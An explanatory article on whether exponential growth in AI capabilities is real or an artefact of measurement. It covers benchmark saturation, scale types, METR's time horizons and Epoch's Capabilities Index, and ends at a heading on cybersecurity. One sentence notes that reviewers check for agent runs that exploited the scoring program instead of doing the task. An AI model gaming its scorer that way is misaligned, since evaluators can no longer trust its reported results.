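# Is exponential progress in AI capabilities real or an artefact of measurement?

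## What would it mean for AI progress to be exponential?

Researchers track AI progress by giving successive systems the same tests and plotting the scores against the systems' release dates. Most of these plots rise, many steeply, and researchers, investors and journalists often call the rise exponential. Critics reply that some of the steepness may be a measurement artefact, meaning that it comes from how progress is measured and not from the systems themselves. Judging who is right requires knowing how the tests work, what exponential growth is, and what kind of scale can show it.

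### Benchmarks, floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a model to reason at length and run code before it submits an answer that a program can check. The score is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

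A percentage score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it can hide real differences between systems near either limit. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%. Those three models may have differed in mathematical ability, but the problems were too hard to show it. Similarly, two models that both score 99% may differ a good deal on harder problems.

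A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, uses much the same definition. It notes that researchers had not agreed on whether "saturation" meant near-human performance, a fixed ceiling or a loss of statistical separation.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch on 11 July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch launched the tier with 50 problems, most of them by professors and postdoctoral researchers who had each condensed some weeks of research into one question. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the 97.6% on a corrected set and solved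 the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. That score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so a better model could solve only one more of them.

The rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 reflects corrections to the test and a larger text allowance as well as better models. On the original problems, GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro then raised it to 31% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set, in which it had repaired twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that blogs about AI, reported that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old set and about 72.5% on the new one, so many of the answers marked wrong had apparently been right.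 Epoch had also allowed models ten times as much text per problem from November 2025, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Once a benchmark saturates, researchers need a harder one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, introduced 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, and Astra scored 3%. The same model is thus at the ceiling of one test and near the floor of the next, and nobody can plot the two percentages on one line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. In 2013 a forecaster could have extended the curve for speech recognition to 2015, but could not have used it to predict that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

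To see a trend over many years, researchers have to put successive benchmarks on a common scale. The debate centres on two such scales, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The ECI is a single score per model that Epoch estimates from dozens of benchmarks.

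### Growth by a constant factor

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". In mathematics a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the factor can be small. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially and take about 35 years to double. If x₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

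A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 after 7, 14, 21 and 28 months, and 1,024 after 70 months, a little under six years. A quantity that starts at 1 and instead adds 1 every seven months reaches 5 after 28 months and 11 after 70. Both go from 1 to 2 in the first seven months, so a short record is not enough to distinguish them.

On an ordinary chart the doubling quantity looks flat for years and then shoots up. A logarithmic axis makes it easier to read, because on such an axis equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

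log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Analysts who suspect exponential growth therefore put the quantity on a logarithmic axis and look for a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the doubling time bends it.

A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long. Starting from the 5% of July 2025, four doublings would bring it to 80%, and a fifth to an impossible 160%. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the floor, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling. A series of models that improved at a perfectly even pace could produce this curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI, argues that shrinking gains as scores approach 100% do not prove that AI progress is stalling. Similarly, rapid gains in the middle may only mean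 that the test had many problems of similar difficulty.

### What kind of scale can show a doubling

Whether a quantity doubles depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the usual classification of scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also mean equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale adds a true zero, where there is none of the thing, and "twice as much" has meaning only on a scale of this kind.

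Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the scale's zero, the freezing point of water, is a convention. In Fahrenheit, 10°C and 20°C are 50 and 68 degrees. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are about 283 and 293, so 20°C is 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

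Exam marks are trickier because the answer depends on what they are supposed to measure. They form a ratio scale when they count correct answers, so six is 50% more than four. But they do little more than rank pupils by mathematical ability, and *General capability* calls it absurd to conclude that the pupil with six is 50% better at mathematics. If the examiner added ten questions so easy that both pupils got them all right, the marks would become 16 and 14, and the lead would shrink from 50% to 14% even though neither pupil's ability had changed.

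The same thing can happen to a trend. Suppose that a test gives the best AI system of each year the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the scale has a true zero, the thing measured doubles every year. If only the intervals between scores are meaningful, someone else may put the zero elsewhere and report 101, 102, 104, 108 and 116. Growth is now about 1% in the first year and 7% in the last, so there is no constant doubling time. The yearly gains still double, so improvement is still accelerating. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, someone may relabel them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the order but removes the acceleration.

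Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, avoids this difficulty because components can be counted and a count of zero means there are none. Nobody has an equivalent count for AI capability, and *General capability* argues that no existing measure of it has meaningful intervals, let alone a meaningful zero.

### Three claims in one sentence

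People who say that AI is "improving exponentially, and faster than before" make three claims that each need their own evidence: that newer systems are better, that the improvement is exponential, and that its rate has changed.

An ordinal scale is enough to show that newer systems are better. Researchers have to give old and new systems the same tasks under the same conditions and see which do better, and stretching the scale cannot reverse the order. They also have to specify what the systems are better at. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads on Epoch's overall index and its mathematics index but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

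For this claim, an artefact would be a higher score without greater ability. Unequal test conditions can produce one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with a version adapted to OpenAI's models. Leaked answers could also produce an artefact. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared results on those 28 with results on the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. A leak should have the opposite effect, although with so few problems the gap was not statistically significant.

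The claim that AI systems are improving exponentially is much stronger than the claim that they are improving. Supporting it requires a ratio scale, data that cover several doublings, and a check that no other curve fits the data as well. The exponential shape would be an artefact if it came from the scale. For instance, systems might improve in equal steps, while the analyst's unit of measurement turns each step into a multiplication. Newer systems would still be better than older ones, but the straight line on the logarithmic axis would come from the unit.

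Whether the rate of progress has changed is a separate question from whether progress is exponential. A car can speed up without its speed growing exponentially, so an interval scale is enough to show a change in rate. But the same measure must be used before and after the supposed change, with enough systems on each side. An error that inflates every system's result by the same factor raises the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that inflates recent results more than earlier ones makes the line steeper, which looks like acceleration. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and produces the time-horizon estimates, corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026 that had modestly inflated its results in this way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the estimates by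 up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence about one of these claims as evidence about another. Showing that the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks gives no reason to doubt that the newest models are better than those of 2023. Astra's success on the last Tier 4 problem is good evidence that models have improved at mathematics, but almost no evidence that anything has a constant doubling time.

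### Why the answer matters

METR's chart of time horizons has spread the word "exponential" well beyond the research community. *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the chart's appeal to a rare combination of a somewhat meaningful vertical axis and a somewhat predictable trend. A New York Times article republished by The Indian Express describes investors and researchers searching each update for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration, and AI companies competing for the highest value. The reporter also links the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on chips and data centres, but this is his impression, and the article does not show what they would have spent without the chart. Benchmarks also inform policy and regulation, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

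The exact claim matters most in forecasts. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post, put current growth at a factor of ten a year and took this to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of what a skilled person can do. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If sustained for five years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 380 and the faster by 100,000. A forecaster who mistakes an artefact for a change of rate can therefore get the five-year time horizon wrong by a factor of more than 200, even if every new system really is better than the last.

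METR's original study made a more cautious claim than many readers took from it. It projected that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Second Thoughts found that many people took this as confirmation that AGI would arrive in the same period. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the Times reporter that her team had not expected such a straight line and that she was not sure how long it would continue.

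## How are test scores turned into a long trend line?

Schools also need a common scale when pupils sit different exams, because 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, provides this scale by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. METR's time horizon and Epoch's ECI adapt the idea to AI.

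### From ability to a score

Item response models assume that the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The assumed curve that converts this gap into an expected score is the link function. METR and Epoch both use the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the gap is 0 and the expected score is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, 3 gives 95% and 5 gives 99.3%. A gap of −1 gives 27%. Near the ceiling, a large gain in ability therefore adds very little to the score.

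The calculation also works backwards, from a score to a gap. A score of 80% means four successes for every failure, so the odds of success are 4. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which here is 1.39. Log-odds are easier to work with than percentages because they have no upper or lower limit.

Most versions of the model also multiply the gap by a number α, called the discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The larger α is, the narrower the range of ability over which scores rise from low to high.

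The logistic curve is an assumption that nobody has derived from how AI systems work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues chose it because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and to level off at both ends. They also note that benchmark scores have generally followed an S-shape over time and as developers used more computing power. Another S-shaped curve could fit about as well and would space the models differently.

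### How METR collects and times its tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all of them from three sets:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is the file whose name ends in ".sh".
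- HCAST contributes 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take between 1 minute and 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.
- RE-Bench has 7 research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of 8 hours. In one of them, the test-taker has to make a training program run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

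METR wrote the SWAA questions because the shortest HCAST tasks were too long to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The trend since 2019 therefore depends on joining the two sets correctly, but METR timed them differently. For SWAA, its own staff used a web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. For HCAST, outside contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI models, and their times include reading the instructions. In a sample of 50 recordings, reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. The times for the two sets are therefore not quite comparable, and Kwa and colleagues found a jump in the models' success rates where the sets meet. But the join cannot explain most of the trend. When they left out SWAA and looked only at 2023 to 2025, the time horizon grew about 20% faster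 than over the whole period.

The human times come from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues based the task lengths only on successful attempts, which were about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. They left out the failures partly because many had causes that do not apply to an AI model. For example, some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task for an easier one.

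Leaving out failures makes tasks seem shorter than they are. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after six, its recorded length is two hours. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated both the time horizons of recent models and the pace of improvement. They also calculated that the contractors themselves had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as artificially low, for the same reasons they excluded failures.

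The task times are also biased in the other direction, because the contractors had never seen the code and so needed longer than someone who does the job every day. In a small test on METR's own software, one fix took the code's maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its results, therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If the bias inflates every task's time by the same factor, it doesn't change the doubling time.

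When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which means multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. For two people who need 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Some people tend to take several times as long as others, and the geometric mean gives the slowest person less influence. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the AI models' success better than the ordinary average did.

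METR had no usable human times for 21 of the original tasks. Its researchers estimated the lengths from similar tasks and from informal runs that staff had done to check that the tasks worked. Estimates became more important in January 2026, when METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The newest models' time horizons depend mostly on these long tasks, and most of the tasks' lengths are estimates. If the researchers had estimated every long task at twice its true length, a model whose time horizon falls in that range would get roughly double the correct value.

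### From success rates to a time horizon

METR then gives the same tasks to each AI model. A scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and see the results, turns it into an agent that can work through many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now uses six runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

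Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when the agent reaches a threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, this threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so a group of nine counts three times as much as a task on its own.

For each agent, METR then fits the curve

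P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's time horizon and α is the slope. (Kwa and colleagues write β for the slope.) The task lengths are known, so the computer only has to find the values of h and α that best match the successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is why h is the 50% time horizon.

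For example, suppose an agent has a time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. With the logarithm of task length taken to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. An 8-hour task is one doubling longer than the time horizon, so its log-odds are −0.6 and the chance of success is 35%. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter, so its log-odds are 1.2 and the chance is 77%.

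The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. A success rate of 80% requires log-odds of 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is about 2.3 doublings. Halving 4 hours 2.3 times leaves about 48 minutes. So the agent with a "4-hour time horizon" reaches 80% reliability, a fairly weak standard, only on tasks about one fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones.

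The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, and an agent does not have an even chance on each of them. METR's example is GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human is therefore only a rough measure of how difficult it is for an AI model.

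METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or just under twelve doublings. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest models it could still get and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

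Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single time horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift all the models' results in the same direction. This leaves the slope roughly unchanged only if results shift by about the same factor at all task lengths, since newer models' time horizons come from longer tasks.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks come without human completion times, so METR's method cannot use them. Epoch's method needs only the scores. The ECI describes every score with the equation

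score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination. None is known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the models' scores at once.

A benchmark's difficulty here means the capability at which a model should score 50% on it. Even one model's scores give some idea of which benchmarks are harder. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics competition and at 19% on FrontierMath.

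Discrimination, the slope of a benchmark's curve, determines how much more capable a model must be to score higher. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, whereas one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Benchmarks whose problems are all similarly hard tend to have steep curves, so they separate models well for a short time and then saturate.

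Suppose two models, X and Y, score 88% and 27% on benchmark A, which has a slope of 1. The log-odds are 2 and −1, so X is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and Y is 1 unit below it, a gap of 3 units. With a slope of 0.5, the same scores would imply a gap of 6 units.

Suppose that X also takes a harder benchmark, B, which also has a slope of 1, and scores 27%. X is 2 units above the difficulty of A and 1 unit below that of B, so B is 3 units harder than A. A year later, a new model, Z, scores 88% on B. That puts Z 2 units above B, 3 units above X and 6 units above Y.

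Y and Z have never been tested on the same benchmark, and testing both on A or B would reveal little, because the equation predicts that Y would score 2% on B and Z would score 99.3% on A. They can be compared only through X, which was tested on both benchmarks. The ECI consists of many such links and, according to Epoch AI, now joins 41 benchmarks.

The links depend on the accuracy of the equation, which gives every model a single capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do. For instance, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. In the example above, if X were unusually bad at the kind of problem in B, B would look harder than it is, and Z would get too high a score.

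### Where the ECI gets its zero and its unit

Epoch has to choose the zero and the unit of the ECI scale, because the scores alone do not determine them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty keeps all the gaps between them the same, so the predicted scores do not change. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged.

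Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the scale so that the two models score 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is therefore 46% higher on the original scale and 15% higher on the new one, but neither percentage is meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary. Like Celsius, the ECI is at most an interval scale, and whether it is even that depends on the link function.

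### Missing scores and regularisation

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% per model, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

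Smaller models also have more gaps in their test results, because Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, according to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The precision of the scores varies with this coverage. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 144.4, with a 90% interval of about 4 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores almost the same, 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

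The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate. When no model does well on a benchmark, all its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where benchmarks of quite different difficulty produce nearly the same results. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The estimate can change when later models score higher. Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, this can also change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

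If a model gets full marks on every benchmark it takes, raising its estimated capability always improves the equation's fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Regularisation prevents this by penalising extreme values. Ho and colleagues penalised the squares of the parameters. Epoch has since switched to Bayesian modelling, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Epoch leaves capability and difficulty almost unconstrained, but pulls the benchmarks' slopes towards a common range. It also treats scores of 0% and 100% as 0.1% and 99.9%.

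METR's curve fitting also uses regularisation, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it was applied. The regularisation penalty has more influence where there are fewer data. METR has fewer data on its longest tasks, which helps to explain why the correction changed the estimates for recent models most.

### Two versions of one model

METR's equation becomes Epoch's if log h stands for capability and log t for difficulty, so the two methods use nearly the same logistic model. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch estimates it from the AI models' scores.

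| | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | log h, estimated | C_m, estimated |
| Difficulty | log t, from human times | D_b, estimated from scores |
| Slope | one for each AI model | one for each benchmark |
| Data | success or failure on single tasks | percentage scores on whole benchmarks |
| Unit | hours of human work | points, fixed by two chosen models |

METR's scale is in hours of human time, a unit that has meaning outside the test and a true zero. However, errors in the human times cause errors in the result. Epoch's method doesn't use human times, but its scale has no natural unit, and each score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

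METR gives each AI model its own slope, so the ranking of two models can change with the required success rate. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and an 80% time horizon of 48 minutes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% time horizon of about 69 minutes, so it would rank lower at 50% but higher at 80%. Rankings cannot change this way in the ECI, where the more capable model has the higher expected score on every benchmark.

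METR's finding of exponential growth is compatible with Epoch's finding of linear growth, because the ability parameter rises along a straight line in both cases. METR's parameter is the logarithm of a length of time, so each equal step multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Epoch publishes its parameter directly, so each equal step adds the same number of points.

Ho and colleagues made this connection explicit by fitting a formula that converts their capability scores into METR's time horizons:

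time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

In the paper's formula, one extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The best models in the paper's data gained 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year and doubles it about every four months, although the paper's main text gives about five. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but it was fitted to data and may not hold for much more capable models.

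METR calculates each time horizon from tasks, and Epoch calculates capability from scores. Both groups use release dates only to draw the trend, so neither builds a steady rise over time into its estimates.

### The current rates

The published rates depend on the data version and the period covered. Both organisations fit their lines only to models that were at the frontier when they were released.

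| Series and version | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, original suite (2025) | 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 207 days |
| 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2019 | doubles every 196 days |
| 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2023 | doubles every 131 days |
| 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2024 | doubles every 89 days |
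| ECI, non-reasoning models (data of 1 September 2026) | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year |
| ECI, reasoning models (data of 1 September 2026) | since September 2024 | 14 points a year |

Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every seven months. At 131 days per doubling, it grows by a factor of about 7 a year, and at 89 days by a factor of about 17. The series that begins in 2019 mixes old and new measurements, because METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 keep their old values.

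The three rates for Time Horizon 1.1 predate the March 2026 correction, so the true doubling times should be slightly longer. As a rough check, cutting the newest models' time horizons by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. Two years contain about eight doublings of 89 days each, so the doubling time since 2024 would rise by a few days at most.

The series for this suite is close to its end. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It has since published a new round of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

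Epoch AI estimates the current rate of progress at 14 ECI points a year, based on reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. It fitted the trend line to 13 reasoning models that each had the highest ECI when released, from o1-mini (136.6 points, September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5 points, June 2026). Other frontier models had gained 6 points a year, and Epoch interprets the difference as an acceleration.

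When progress is 14 points a year, how fast a benchmark score rises depends on the benchmark's slope. The best models would go from 20% to 80% in a little under a year on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in about two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

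## How closely do different benchmarks agree?

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software or machine learning, so its trend might be specific to those fields. Researchers have since estimated time horizons in other fields, and Epoch has compared dozens of benchmarks. Benchmarks can agree on the level of AI capability (how good the best systems are now), its rate of growth, or the ranking of models.

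Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours in programming and 2 minutes in operating a computer by mouse, and both double every four months. The two measures show the same growth rate, but their levels differ by a factor of 60. They may also rank models differently, if one company's models are better at programming and another's are better with a mouse.

### Time horizons in other domains

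The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR relied almost entirely on existing results. It used nine benchmarks with published scores for many frontier models and some information about how long the tasks take people. They covered graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), school mathematics competitions (MATH and a mock version of the American exam AIME), programming contests (LiveCodeBench) and the operation of a computer or a website (OSWorld and WebArena). METR also used records of Tesla's self-driving software.

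Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, it estimated each model's time horizon and slope as before. For some benchmarks it had only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both. For those, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the time horizon that would produce the observed score.

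For example, suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 80 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a time horizon of 80 minutes should succeed on 50% of the long tasks and 86% of the short ones. An overall score of 68% therefore implies a time horizon of 80 minutes. A score of 90% implies 8.5 hours, even though no task takes people longer than 80 minutes. If the true slope were 1.2, the same score would imply a time horizon of only 3 hours.

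METR saw this error when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where it also had enough data to estimate the slope. The true slope was much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated o4-mini's time horizon and made the trend too steep. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's.

The human times were also rough. For LiveCodeBench, a METR researcher assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. METR therefore described the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy and put more trust in the overall pattern across benchmarks.

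The results were fairly consistent across domains. In science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group, with a time horizon of about 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

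Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving in which the human never had to take over as success on a one-hour task. If failures come at a constant rate and are k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% when t is k · ln 2. The time horizon is therefore about 0.69 times the average gap between failures. The data came from surveys and tracking apps and covered only Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed to calculate its time horizon, so the 20-month doubling time may not apply to the best self-driving systems.

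### Computer use

The largest gap in time horizons was in computer use. In March 2025, time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning domains, but they were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was about two years behind.

OSWorld tasks are short and easy for people. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reported that people completed about 73% of them, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI system at the time scored 42.5%. Poor mouse control may be one reason. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had planned the right steps. METR doubts that mouse control explains the results on WebArena, where models can read the structure of the page as text. METR had only overall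 scores for OSWorld, so its estimate of the gap depends on the slope it assumed.

Ho also gives an example in the other direction. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that, by a time horizon based on chess, computers of the early 1990s could already do tasks lasting hours or days. The calculation uses a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time. Even so, a time horizon measured in one domain may not apply in another, so a claim such as "AI can do two-hour tasks" needs to specify the kind of task.

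### When task length or price does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR checked this by measuring the slope of this relationship for each model, and left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25.

On video questions, models' success rates fell only slowly, or not at all, as length increased. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on Video-MME questions about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But the length of a video is a poor guide to the work involved, since a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter for the answer, and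 the model did about equally well however long those parts were. METR suspects that questions about long videos do not require more steps than questions about short ones.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, is a more surprising case. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, though expensive jobs might be expected to be harder. The skills involved also seem close to those in METR's own software tasks, where the time a task takes humans does predict success. Without a correlation between price and success, a "price horizon", the price of a job that a model completes half the time, would mean little. Models may still be getting better at these jobs, and METR suggests tracking their success rate or the share of the available money they earn.

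METR's comparison included only domains where longer tasks are harder for AI, so the similar rates it found may not hold in other domains. METR also warned that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mainly on skills that none of the benchmarks test. It had almost no domains with short time horizons, so it could not tell whether domains where AI is weak usually catch up or stay behind.

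### Measurements in cybersecurity

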